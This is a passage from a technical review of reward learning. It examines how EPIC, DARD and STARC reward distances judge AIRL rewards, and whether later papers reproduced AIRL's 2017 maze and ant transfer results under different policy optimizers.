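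They measured each distance on three sets of transitions, which came from a policy that acted at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two policies with a 5% chance at each step. The expert's transitions lie mostly around the goal. The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000 and the mean ground-truth returns of nine new policies trained on each frozen reward.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
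|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.43 (state only) and −5.05 (state and action) in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. But new policies trained on the same AIRL rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original policies took, but not on those that a new policy takes early in training.

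The state-action reward's distances are all above 707, so it correlates negatively with the ground truth, at about −0.6 on the mixture. In theory this reward should approach the expert's advantage function, which could also be far from the ground truth by this measure. But an advantage function would still train a good policy in the original maze, and this reward didn't.

The state-only reward contained some information about the goal, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.67. It still failed the retraining test, so its failure in the altered maze is weak evidence that it depended on the old dynamics. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2017 experiment, in which a state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true reward in the altered maze.

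The distance broadly predicted which rewards would work in the altered maze. The two rewards with distances of 0.1 or less trained good policies there, and the two with distances above 0.4 trained bad ones. But retraining in the original maze split the four rewards in the same way, so the distance's main advantage was speed. In a simpler task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training the policies for a comparable test took over four hours. The distance didn't rank the good rewards correctly, because the preference reward was two to three times as far from the ground truth as the regression reward, but its policies did better in the altered maze.

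Each AIRL row describes a single learned reward. The nine policies trained on the state-only reward got nearly identical scores, so this particular reward was reliably bad, but another run of AIRL might have produced a better one. Choosing the run with the best return may not have helped, because McKinney and colleagues found that longer training improved the original policy and made new ones worse. The evidence for the distance itself is somewhat broader, since Gleave and colleagues also retrained policies on rewards saved partway through learning and found that the distance closely tracked how much return those policies lost.

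The table is a poor guide to which learning method is best. Regression and preference learning had access to the ground-truth reward on transitions from the same kinds of policies later used to measure the distances, while AIRL had only demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues say they were evaluating distances, not learning methods.

### Choosing the transitions

The distance can miss a serious fault in a reward if the chosen transitions don't cover the area where it occurs. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the ground truth except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance was 17 on the random policy's transitions and 0.05 on the expert's, so it looked closer to the truth than any learned reward. New policies trained on it scored about −30 in both mazes.

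The mixture revealed the problem because it often got around the wall and then wandered away from the goal. Mirage's distance under the mixture was 397, almost the same as state-only AIRL's 404. A reward that is wrong in one place can therefore have the same distance as one that is wrong in many places, so anyone repairing a reward would have to look at where its errors are.

Gleave and colleagues also measured the distances on four deliberately bad sets of transitions:

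- **Shuffled:** states, actions and next states from the random policy, each drawn separately, so that the agent jumps around the maze.
- **Noise:** states and next states with every component drawn from a normal distribution, and actions drawn uniformly.
- **Jail:** a random policy confined to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
- **Wrong corner:** a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

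| Reward | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |

The 95% upper limits are at most 3 points higher. They run from 129 to 706 for regression, from 541 to 713 for state-only AIRL and from 559 to 774 for state-action AIRL. Regression's high values come mostly from the jail, so these ranges alone understate its advantage over AIRL. The ground-truth reward probably barely changes within the jail's small square, so the correlation there mostly measures the network's small errors. On the other three sets, regression and preference learning do better than both AIRL rewards.

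Gleave and colleagues report that the ranking changed on only one of the four sets. Their figures show two changes, because the two AIRL rewards also swap places on the wrong-corner set.

### Transitions that cannot happen

To calculate m(s), EPIC pairs each state with next states from anywhere in the data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that many of these transitions are impossible. A home robot can't teleport across a room, for example, so a reward network never trains on that transition and its output there is arbitrary. These arbitrary outputs can give a good reward a bad EPIC score.

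Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states. It replaces each reward with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where E is an average, A is a random action, S' is where that action leads from s, and S'' is where it leads from s'. The last term can still include an impossible step from S' to S'', but the two states are usually close together. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

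Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a task where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on a regression reward did better than those trained on the true reward, yet the regression reward's EPIC distance on random transitions was 690 (again multiplied by 1,000), compared with a DARD distance of 28. The gap is partly by design, because they chose input features that were likely to go wrong on impossible transitions. They did not do this for a simulated reaching arm, but EPIC still placed a preference reward closer to the true reward than a regression reward, even though policies trained on the preference reward scored 33 and those trained on the regression reward scored 82. DARD placed the regression reward closer, which matches the policy scores.

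In the maze, however, DARD did badly. For a regression reward, DARD gave distances of 195 on the random policy's transitions and 480 on the expert's, while EPIC gave 15 and 34. The policies trained on this reward scored −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the ground truth, so the reward was imperfect. But a distance of 480 would place it about as far from the true reward as state-only AIRL's reward.

Wulfe and colleagues blame the maze's short time steps. In one step, the agent ends up in nearly the same place with nearly the same reward whichever action it takes. Once DARD has subtracted the rewards of neighbouring transitions, little remains except the network's noise. When they made each time step five times longer, DARD's distances fell to 16 and 48. They didn't test an AIRL reward in the maze.

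Their objection to EPIC probably matters little for the AIRL distances. For a state-only reward g(s), C reduces to γ times the difference between g(s') and the average of g. EPIC then evaluates g only at states in the data, and any h term cancels. For the state-action reward, EPIC also pairs those states with actions from elsewhere in the data. Some of these pairs may be rare, but the agent could take any of those actions in any state.

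The shuffled set supports this. Shuffling the random policy's transitions made most of them impossible, but state-only AIRL changed only from 572 to 573 and state-action AIRL from 776 to 771. Regression, whose network also takes the next state as input, rose from 36 to 128.

### What a large distance means

A small EPIC distance guarantees a small loss of return under any dynamics, provided that the chosen transitions cover what the best policies do, but the bound is loose. With rewards of 1 or −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200 points, and the bound reaches 200 by a distance of 0.125 even with ideal coverage. The AIRL rewards' distances in the main comparison were all above 0.4, so the bound does not limit their loss any further, and the evidence against them comes from the retrained policies.

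A reward can also be badly wrong and still train a good policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give an example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using a small grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The reward they learned by regression gave 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. In a new grid with two goal blocks, covering one left the other visible, so the learned reward at the goal was about 0 instead of 1. It was slightly lower everywhere else, and new policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues also point out that EPIC needs a known ground-truth reward, which people usually lack when they have to learn one.

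In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed distances between rewards that give both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. These distances take the environment's dynamics into account and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with lost return, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimation was much harder on the reaching arm, where the estimated distance between the ground truth and a shaped copy was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38.

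Anyone using a STARC distance to judge reuse would have to calculate it with the target environment's dynamics. In the example of the two buttons with swapped wires, under the old wiring the four stored numbers rank every policy correctly, so their STARC distance from the true reward is 0. EPIC, measured over every combination of state, action and next state, would give a positive distance even before the wires were swapped.

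Skalse and colleagues did not test adversarial rewards, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) did in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They introduced a distance designed for data that cover few of the possible transitions. For a number of agents, they ran AIRL separately on several batches of trajectories per agent, then used the distances between the learned rewards to identify which agent each reward came from. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, they identified the right agent 92% of the time with the new distance, 87% with EPIC and 86% with DARD.

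These AIRL rewards clearly contained information about the agents, but Nyanhongo and colleagues did not measure how close the learned rewards were to the agents' true rewards. A reward consisting only of the logarithm of each agent's action probabilities could pass the same test.

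## Later attempts to repeat the transfer results

Between 2018 and 2022, five papers tested AIRL, or a close variant, in environments different from the one where it had learned its reward. Each paper was promoting another method and used AIRL mainly as a baseline to beat.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, introduced VAIRL, a version of AIRL that limits how much information passes through the discriminator. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced EAIRL, which added empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect where it ends up next. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* switched the policy optimizer to SAC. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, aimed for a method that learns from stored samples and so needs less practice. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding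 Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, matched the expert's behaviour a short stretch at a time. They tested their method with noisy motors instead of on the maze or the disabled ant.

A low AIRL score in these papers can mean three things:

- AIRL never imitated the expert in the source environment, so it may have had no good reward to pass on.
- AIRL imitated the expert, but its frozen reward could not train a policy in the target environment.
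- The reward transferred, but less well than in 2017.

The table covers the two tasks that Fu and colleagues introduced.

| Paper | Policy optimizer | Runs | Maze, AIRL | Maze, ground truth | Ant, AIRL | Ant, ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | 5 | −8.82 | −8.45 | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Peng and colleagues | TRPO | 5 | −15.3 | −5.1 | not tested | not tested |
| *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | TRPO | 5 | −8.07 | −4.98 | 175.5 | 432.7 |
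| *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | SAC | 10 | succeeded, high variance (plot only) | −7.33 | failed (plot only) | 1,089 |
| Hoshino and colleagues | not stated | 5 | −44.4 | −8.4 | −9.1 | 729.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | SAC | 10 or 3 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The ground-truth columns give the score of a policy trained on the true reward in the altered environment, except for the −5.1, which is the score of the expert who supplied the demonstrations. Raw scores from different rows are hard to compare. On the disabled ant, for example, a policy trained on the true reward earned 315.5 in 2017 and 1,089 in 2020. Either the robots or the training differed, so the share of the ground-truth score is a safer measure.

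### The two closest reruns

The most faithful rerun is in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It kept both tasks, TRPO, five runs and the settings Fu and colleagues had suggested, and it trained new policies in the target environments. State-only AIRL scored 175.5 on the disabled ant, which is 41% of the ground-truth score, the same share as in 2017. The match is partly luck, because the shares are 33% in the rerun and 48% in 2017 if the baseline is the state-action reward's score instead of zero. But in both experiments, the learned reward got the ant moving and left it well below the ground-truth score.

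In the maze, the state-only reward scored −8.07, slightly better than the −8.82 from 2017, but the ground-truth policy also did better, at −4.98. The state-only reward closed 78% of the gap between the state-action reward and the ground truth, compared with 98% in 2017. I'd call this a successful but somewhat weaker repetition of the maze result.

The rerun also gives evidence on whether the 2017 ant score averaged good runs with failed ones. The rerun's five scores had a standard deviation of 27, which indicates that all five were mediocre. A mixture of runs at the ground-truth level and runs at the state-action level, with the same mean, would have had a standard deviation of about 180.

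The paper attributes the poor result to the missing torque penalty, which a state-only reward cannot include. The ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The explanation is plausible, and EAIRL, whose reward does take the action as input, scored 348.4. But EAIRL also changed the shaping term and the policy's training, so its better score is not clear evidence that the missing penalty was the cause.

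The same paper reports imitation scores from 20 demonstrations. State-only AIRL reached 29% of the expert's score on the healthy ant, while state-action AIRL reached 69%. In the transfer test on the disabled ant, however, the state-only reward did better, scoring 175.5 against 46.1. A method that imitates poorly can apparently still learn the more useful reward. But the imitation and transfer scores aren't strictly comparable, because EAIRL used different settings for the two kinds of test, and AIRL may have too.

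Peng and colleagues mirrored the 2017 maze, so the way round the wall was on the opposite side. Plain AIRL averaged −15.3 with a standard deviation of 7.8. Three runs near −9 and two near −25 would give about those figures, which fits their remark that the reward sometimes overfitted and failed to transfer. They then added a gradient penalty, a common stabilising technique that discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output. AIRL's score rose to −9.14 and the standard deviation fell to 0.4. Their new method, VAIRL, scored −9.18 with the same penalty, so it had no advantage over AIRL on this maze when both used the penalty.

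AIRL did much worse in a larger maze with two internal walls. It scored −0.2 without the penalty and −0.14 with it, while the expert scored 153.2. VAIRL with the penalty scored 156.5, so transfer was possible in this maze. Peng and colleagues attributed AIRL's failure to training that was too unstable to produce a meaningful reward. They do not report scores for the original policies, so it is unclear whether AIRL had imitated the expert in the first place.

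### GAIL's reward in the mirrored maze

Peng and colleagues also trained new policies on GAIL's reward in the altered maze, a test that was missing in 2017. The average score was −24.6, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Each of an episode's 100 steps lowers the score by the distance to the goal plus a tiny amount for the action. The agent was therefore about 0.25 units from the goal on average, compared with 0.05 for the expert and 0.09 for AIRL with the gradient penalty.

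GAIL had no gradient penalty in this test, so the fair comparison is with plain AIRL. AIRL scored 9.3 points higher, about twice the standard error of the difference with five runs each. This is decent evidence that GAIL's reward transfers less well, but far from conclusive. GAIL's reward was also not tested in the original maze, so the moved wall may not be the cause of its lower score.

VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits the discriminator's information, did even worse at −65.6. VAIL had imitated all five skills more closely than GAIL on Peng and colleagues' humanoid tasks, so here too, better imitation did not mean a better frozen reward. In the larger maze, VAIL did better than GAIL, scoring 20.8 to GAIL's 1.0. One run at about 100 and four near 1 would produce VAIL's standard deviation of 39.7 there. If that is what happened, an ordinary discriminator reward transferred once to a maze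 where AIRL's reward never did.

### When AIRL had not learned the original task

Hoshino and colleagues report some of the lowest transfer scores for AIRL, but their version could not make even the standard ant walk. With one expert trajectory and a million steps of practice, AIRL scored −44.0 on that ant, where the expert scored 4,875. With 16 trajectories it scored 21.7. It scored 22.4 on Hopper, against 3,299 for the expert, and made much progress only on HalfCheetah, where it reached 28% of the expert's score. A reward from such a run is unlikely to work on the two altered ants they tried. AIRL scored −9.1 on the ant with two short legs and −42.8 on the one with all its legs doubled in length.

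Hoshino and colleagues blame their results on too little training. They trained their rewards for the transfer tests for only 500,000 steps, to avoid overfitting to the current policy, while Peng and colleagues trained four times as long in the maze (200 iterations of 10,000 steps). Hoshino and colleagues also warn that AIRL needs a lot of tuning and that minor differences can make it fail. They tuned its learning rates, but it still failed on most tasks.

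Their maze result is harder to classify, because they don't report how well AIRL imitated in the original maze. AIRL scored −44.4, worse than two imitation policies moved over unchanged, which scored −32.1 and −36.0. But f-IRL, which transferred well to the ant with short legs, scored −120.0 in this maze, so the set-up was hard for more than one method. Their own method, OPIRL, scored −14.4. The ground-truth score of −8.4 is almost the same as in 2017, and if the two mazes are comparable, OPIRL did worse than AIRL did in the original experiment.

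The form of the reward may also explain the low AIRL scores. In their equations, Hoshino and colleagues write AIRL's reward as a function of the state and the action, which is the version that failed to transfer in 2017. If their baseline also used this version, its failure in the maze agrees with Fu and colleagues' results.

Xu and colleagues changed the dynamics differently, by adding random noise to every motor command. They learned each reward without noise, then used it to train a policy with noise. They moved GAIL's policy to the noisy setting without retraining it, as was done in 2017. The table gives ground-truth returns, and its target columns are for the higher of the two noise levels.

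| Task | Expert, no noise | AIRL, original policy | AIRL, retrained with noise | GAIL, original policy | GAIL, same policy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −154.7 | −131.6 | −304.5 | −207.1 | −270.8 |
| LunarLander | 232.0 | 174.5 | 22.3 | 170.0 | 78.3 |
| Hopper | 3,222 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 2,643 | 132 |
| Walker2d | 4,999 | −2.5 | 1,787 | 2,489 | 124 |
| Ant | 5,759 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2,785 | −79.9 |
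| CarRacing | 903 | −22.0 | −24.0 | 2.6 | −49.9 |

On Hopper, Walker2d and CarRacing, AIRL's original policy had learned essentially nothing. The ant had probably not learned to run either. It scored 1,000 points with a standard deviation of only 0.8, and a motionless ant would get almost exactly that score from the survival bonus alone.

The Walker2d result is odd because the original policy scored −2.5, but policies trained on the same reward with noisy motors averaged 1,787. That is higher than the 1,090 from f-IRL's reward, even though f-IRL had imitated the expert almost perfectly. The noise may have helped the new policies explore, or the original optimization may have got stuck. Either way, a failed imitation run does not prove that its reward is useless, although it is a bad starting point for a transfer test.

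### Good imitation followed by poor transfer

The LunarLander result is much stronger evidence against AIRL's reward. In this task a small spacecraft has to land, and AIRL's original policy reached about three quarters of the expert's score. With noisy motors, the policy trained on its reward scored 22.3, while GAIL's unchanged policy still managed 78.3. An expert flying with the same noise scored 164.5, so the noise had not made the task impossible. On Pendulum, AIRL had matched the expert, and the policy trained on its reward again did worse than GAIL's old one. (Xu and colleagues' table of relative scores puts AIRL slightly ahead of GAIL there, which contradicts their table of returns.)

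Even so, the LunarLander results do not show that the change in dynamics caused the failure. The noise-free scores come from the policies trained alongside the rewards. Xu and colleagues did not train a new policy on the frozen reward without noise, and such a policy might also have failed.

The EAIRL paper gives another clear case of imitation without transfer. State-action AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL on four standard tasks, but policies trained on its reward reached only 11% of the ground-truth score on the disabled ant and scored −19.3 in the maze. This supports the less contested half of the 2017 result, that rewards which take the action as input transfer badly when learned with ordinary AIRL.

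*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the state-only reward trained a good policy on the healthy ant but failed on the disabled one. The paper suggests that the leg sizes chosen in 2017 may have made it easier to relearn how to walk. But SAC reached 1,089 on the disabled ant with the ground-truth reward, so the robot's body did not prevent it from moving.

This experiment differs from the original in two important ways. First, it continued training the policy from the source environment instead of starting a new one, and according to the paper, that policy did not explore much. An ant that has already learned to run sideways could stay stuck in that gait even with a perfect reward. Second, the method trained its policy on g alone, without AIRL's shaping and entropy terms. This version was chosen after four were compared on the healthy ant with a single random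 seed, and the usual AIRL reward did far worse under SAC.

The same method succeeded in the maze, but its results varied widely between runs. Letting an expert act for up to 100 steps before the learner took over improved the scores and reduced the variation. This may be useful, but it makes the test easier, because the learner can start in places it would otherwise have had to find using the reward.

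### How much weight the baselines can bear

None of the five papers is an exact replication. The two that kept TRPO come closest, and both found that a state-only AIRL reward can transfer to the altered maze. These successes deserve more weight than the failures. A baseline can fail because of a bad setting, a short run or a mistake in the code, and researchers presenting a better method have little reason to find out which. A transferable reward is much less likely to arise by accident. The EAIRL paper reported that AIRL worked reasonably well on both tasks, even though a failure would have made its own method look better. Peng and colleagues' result is less independent, because Sergey Levine co-wrote both their paper and the 2017 one.

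The failures also overlap, because Xu and colleagues took their AIRL code from Ni and colleagues' repository and used the published settings for the simulated robots. Their scores on Hopper and Walker2d matched Ni and colleagues' near-zero scores, so this is better described as one implementation failing twice than as two separate failures of AIRL. It's also unclear how many times Xu and colleagues ran it, because their main text gives ten repetitions and their appendix gives three.

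The amount of expert data also differs greatly. Peng and colleagues saved 107 trajectories from each of five expert policies, or 535 in total. The off-policy paper used 50. Hoshino and colleagues used 16 in their maze and chose them to include a variety of goal positions. Fu and colleagues' maze had a single fixed goal.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites the off-policy paper, Hoshino and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues as evidence that AIRL transfers poorly even with SAC, and argues that SAC is part of the problem. But of the three, only Xu and colleagues clearly tested ordinary AIRL with SAC, and they did not test it on the maze or the ant. The off-policy paper changed the reward used for training and kept the old policy, and Hoshino and colleagues do not say which optimizer they used for AIRL.

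Ni and colleagues did not match the published ant score, and Gleave and colleagues' state-only reward failed in the maze. Both findings weaken the case for AIRL. Several groups have supported the maze result, but it is not reliable from run to run. The ant result has only one good repetition, which also reached only about two fifths of the ground-truth score.

A proper replication would use the original environments and optimizer and report the original policy's score next to the transfer score. It would also train new policies on each frozen reward in the source environment, which none of these five papers reports doing for AIRL. The maze is small enough to do this with many more than five runs. Plotting the individual scores would show how often AIRL's reward transfers, which can't be determined from the mean of −15.3 alone.

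## Whether the policy optimizer explains the weak transfer

The weak AIRL baselines published between 2020 and 2022 may have failed because of the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the policy alongside the discriminator. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both argue this, but they explain it differently. Both papers recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC).

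PPO is on-policy. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, uses it for a few updates, and discards it. TRPO, the optimizer in the 2017 experiments, works in much the same way. SAC is off-policy. It keeps learning from stored transitions, including those from much older versions of the policy, so it usually needs far fewer steps in the environment. SAC also adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, to the reward, while PPO can run without one.

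### The crossed experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran AIRL with PPO and with SAC, froze the rewards, and trained new policies on each kind of reward with both algorithms. They compared the four combinations on five transfers, with five random seeds. Three transfers were between mazes: from the 2017 maze to the version with the wall moved, from the 2017 maze to the more complicated PointMaze-Multi, and from PointMaze-Double, another complicated maze, to PointMaze-Multi. In the other two, they used a reward learned on the healthy ant to train an ant with two disabled legs or an ant with legs twice as long.

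Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best in all five transfers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting scores closely matched those of SAC policies trained on the ground-truth reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Using PPO for both steps also beat the remaining methods on the first maze transfer, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the same for the other four.

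The gap between PPO and SAC in the target environment shows that a low transfer score can come from the retraining. Both algorithms trained on rewards learned with PPO, and SAC scored higher. The ground-truth comparison used only SAC, so PPO might have fallen just as far short if it had trained on the true reward for the million steps each new policy had.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tests whether the good result depended on when the reward was frozen. It uses six checkpoints from the last million steps of reward learning (4 to 5 million steps in the mazes, 9 to 10 million on the ant). SAC policies trained well on all six. But these checkpoints share most of their training, so they can't show whether a second run of AIRL would produce an equally good reward.

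Neither paper states how many rewards the experiment learned. The five seeds are for the target environment, so there may have been only one PPO reward and one SAC reward for each of the three source environments. The number matters because Gleave and colleagues found large differences between AIRL runs. With one reward of each kind per environment, PPO's would do better in all three by chance one time in eight, even if the optimizer made no difference. The two papers describe the design and results in almost the same words, so they are best counted as one experiment.

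The results appear only as learning curves, without final scores. For the lengthened ant, the axis is marked up to 3,000 in the main plot but only up to 1,750 in the checkpoint test in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the plotting software fitted the axes to the data, as it normally does, PPO followed by SAC stayed below 2,000 points in the checkpoint test, while the highest curve in the main plot, or the shaded band around it, reached nearly 3,000. That curve is presumably the ground-truth one, in which case "closely matching" is generous for this ant. The gap looks smaller for the disabled ant, where the marks go up to 800 in the main plot and 600 in the checkpoint test.

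### SAC was the better imitator

AIRL learned faster and reached higher returns with SAC than with PPO in the source environments, where the experts scored −7.73 in the 2017 maze, −10.61 in PointMaze-Double and 2,519 on the ant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same advantage for SAC on Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where AIRL with SAC nearly matched the expert.

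Ni and colleagues found that AIRL with SAC failed on Hopper and Walker2d even after heavy tuning. The later version made several policy updates for each discriminator update, to keep the discriminator from overfitting. It also used a buffer of a million expert samples, whereas Ni and colleagues used a single trajectory. The extra data may explain much of the improvement in imitation, but it probably doesn't explain the good transfer from PPO's rewards, which still transferred well with a buffer of 10,000 samples.

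The paper argues that a bad reward cannot produce a good policy. Its transfer results contradict this, because SAC produced the better policies but the worse frozen rewards.

### The entropy explanation

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes SAC's poor rewards to the entropy bonus. Its theorem starts from an expert whose policy π* is the best one for a state-only ground-truth reward r, and a learner that reproduces this policy with SAC. The learner then recovers the reward

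r'(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s')] − k(s) + γαE[log π*(a'|s')],

where k is some function of the state, and E is an average over next states and actions. The terms in k are shaping. The last term depends on how the expert acts in the next state, and therefore on the source dynamics, so the paper concludes that the reward will not transfer. With PPO, α is zero and the last term disappears.

The last term is there only because the theorem gives the bonus to the learner and withholds it from the expert. If both have the same bonus, the log terms cancel and SAC's reward takes the same form as PPO's. If only the expert has it, the same algebra puts an unwanted term in PPO's reward instead. In the experiments, the experts were SAC agents, so they had trained with a bonus. The theory should then favour SAC for learning the reward. (The demonstrations had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which probably refers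 to noise on the actions. The recorded behaviour may therefore have been nearly deterministic, which fits neither case well.)

The theorem's assumptions are also almost impossible to satisfy. The best policy without a bonus always takes the best action, whereas a bonus with finite rewards gives every action some probability. The two policies can be identical only if all actions are equally good in every state. With four actions per state, log π* is then −1.386 everywhere, and this constant doesn't change the best policy if episodes have a fixed length.

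PPO and SAC also differ less than the theorem implies. AIRL's training reward, f − log π(a|s), already contains an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so PPO does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning whenever it trains on this reward. SAC adds its own bonus, for a total weight of 1 + α. In the earlier lever example, where the expert pulls left 80% of the time, PPO would settle at 80% and SAC with α = 1 at 67%.

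Counting entropy twice makes the learner too random, but doesn't necessarily damage the learned reward. In the lever example, f still becomes the logarithm of the expert's probabilities. In a larger environment, the extra randomness makes the learner visit states at different rates from the expert, and f changes to reflect the difference. This could damage the reward, but it should also have made SAC the worse imitator.

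Training SAC on f alone, as the imitation library's code would, removes the double counting. The example in the library's guide uses PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0, so its policy gets no entropy bonus. "AIRL with PPO" can therefore refer to two objectives, depending on the code.

### The variance explanation

Zhang and colleagues drop the entropy theorem and attribute the weak transfer to variance instead. An off-policy algorithm learns from actions that an older policy chose. It can correct for this by multiplying each update by an importance-sampling ratio, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.

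Suppose the current policy pulls the left lever 80% of the time and the old one pulled each lever half the time. The ratio is 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.36. If the old policy had pulled left only 10% of the time, the ratios would be 8 and 0.22, and the variance would rise to 5.4. In on-policy training the ratio is always 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAC's updates are noisier and that the noise interferes with recovering the reward. They reach this explanation partly by elimination, since they argue separately that most environments satisfy the condition AIRL needs.

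SAC's standard update doesn't use this ratio. SAC estimates the value of each action in each state, so it doesn't need to correct for how often older policies chose that action. For each stored transition, it samples the next action from the current policy and uses that action's estimated value to update the estimate for the stored action. PPO uses a ratio of new to old action probabilities because it makes several updates on each batch, but it limits the ratio's effect.

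The argument has two further gaps. The variance calculation uses a formula for the product of independent quantities, but the ratio and the rest of the update both depend on the same action. The calculation also concerns noise in the policy's value estimates, and Zhang and colleagues do not show how that noise would make g depend on the source dynamics.

Training on stored experience from earlier policies could also harm AIRL by distorting the reward itself. The discriminator's formula uses the current policy's action probabilities, which is correct only if the learner's samples came from that policy. Suppose the expert and the learner both now pull left 80% of the time, but only 65% of the stored pulls used to train the discriminator are left. At the discriminator's optimum, exp(f) is the expert's probability times the current policy's, divided by the stored frequency, which gives 0.98 for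 left and 0.11 for right. A new maximum-entropy policy trained on f would then pull left 90% of the time rather than 80%. Whether this happened in the experiment depends on which samples the discriminator received.

An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus would help to separate the two explanations. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested one such algorithm, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), in the 2017 maze, but reports no transfer test. Returns varied widely across ten seeds, which the paper attributes to vanishing gradients. Running PPO with a larger entropy bonus, or SAC with a very small α, would also help to separate the explanations.

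### Which reward moved to the new environment

In both papers, the theory is about a state-only reward, which corresponds to AIRL's g. But the algorithm as written sets the transferred reward to log D − log(1−D), which equals f − log π(a|s) and so includes the source policy's action probabilities. If the experiments followed the algorithm, they did not test the state-only reward in the theorems.

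*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents AIRL's structured discriminator as the remedy for GAIL's dependence on the training dynamics. The remedy works only if the user extracts g from the discriminator.

The choice can change the outcome completely. In the earlier example with doors, the expert wants to be in room A, which the left lever opens. Suppose g takes only the state, so that f depends on the action only through the room it leads to. The source policy has matched the expert by pulling the left lever 80% of the time. The table gives the frozen rewards for left and right, and what a new maximum-entropy policy would do.

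| Frozen reward | Original doors | New policy | Swapped doors | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −0.223 / −1.609 | 80% left | −1.609 / −0.223 | 80% right |
| f − log π | 0 / 0 | 50% left | −1.386 / 1.386 | 94% right |

Freezing g alone gives the same policies as freezing f. The full training reward fails completely with the original doors, but it sends the agent to the correct room after the doors are swapped. The swap changes f, while log π still reflects the policy learned with the original doors, so the two no longer cancel. If the new environment differed only in other places, the two levers would still have the same reward.

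A good transfer score therefore doesn't show that g was correct, or even that the frozen reward could train a policy in the environment where AIRL learned it. Moving a wall leaves most of the maze's transitions unchanged, so a near-perfect imitator's f − log π would be nearly constant over most of the maze. SAC imitated the expert more closely than PPO, and for that reason alone its reward may have provided less signal for training a new policy. This might contribute to PPO's advantage over SAC.

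### Other reasons for the pattern

The experimental pattern can be real even if neither explanation is right. The two reruns that kept TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, partly succeeded, which also fits the pattern. Someone who wants to reuse an AIRL reward therefore has some reason to learn it with PPO and retrain with SAC.

Forgetting is probably a better explanation than entropy or variance, and it would apply even with g frozen. If SAC learned to imitate sooner and then trained for as long as PPO, its discriminator would have spent more of the run training on nearly expert behaviour. Longer training had the same effect on McKinney and colleagues' preference-based rewards.

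Neither paper reports retraining in the source environment, which would be the most informative addition to the crossed experiment.

No other group seems to have published a rerun of the crossed experiment since 2024. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is useful for interpreting the experiment because it divides the error in a target environment into error in the reward, which comes from the source demonstrations, and error from estimating long-run values with limited target data. Changing the first optimizer mainly affects the reward error, and changing the second mainly affects the value estimates. The paper proposes taking the target environment into account while learning the reward, which PPO followed by SAC does not do.

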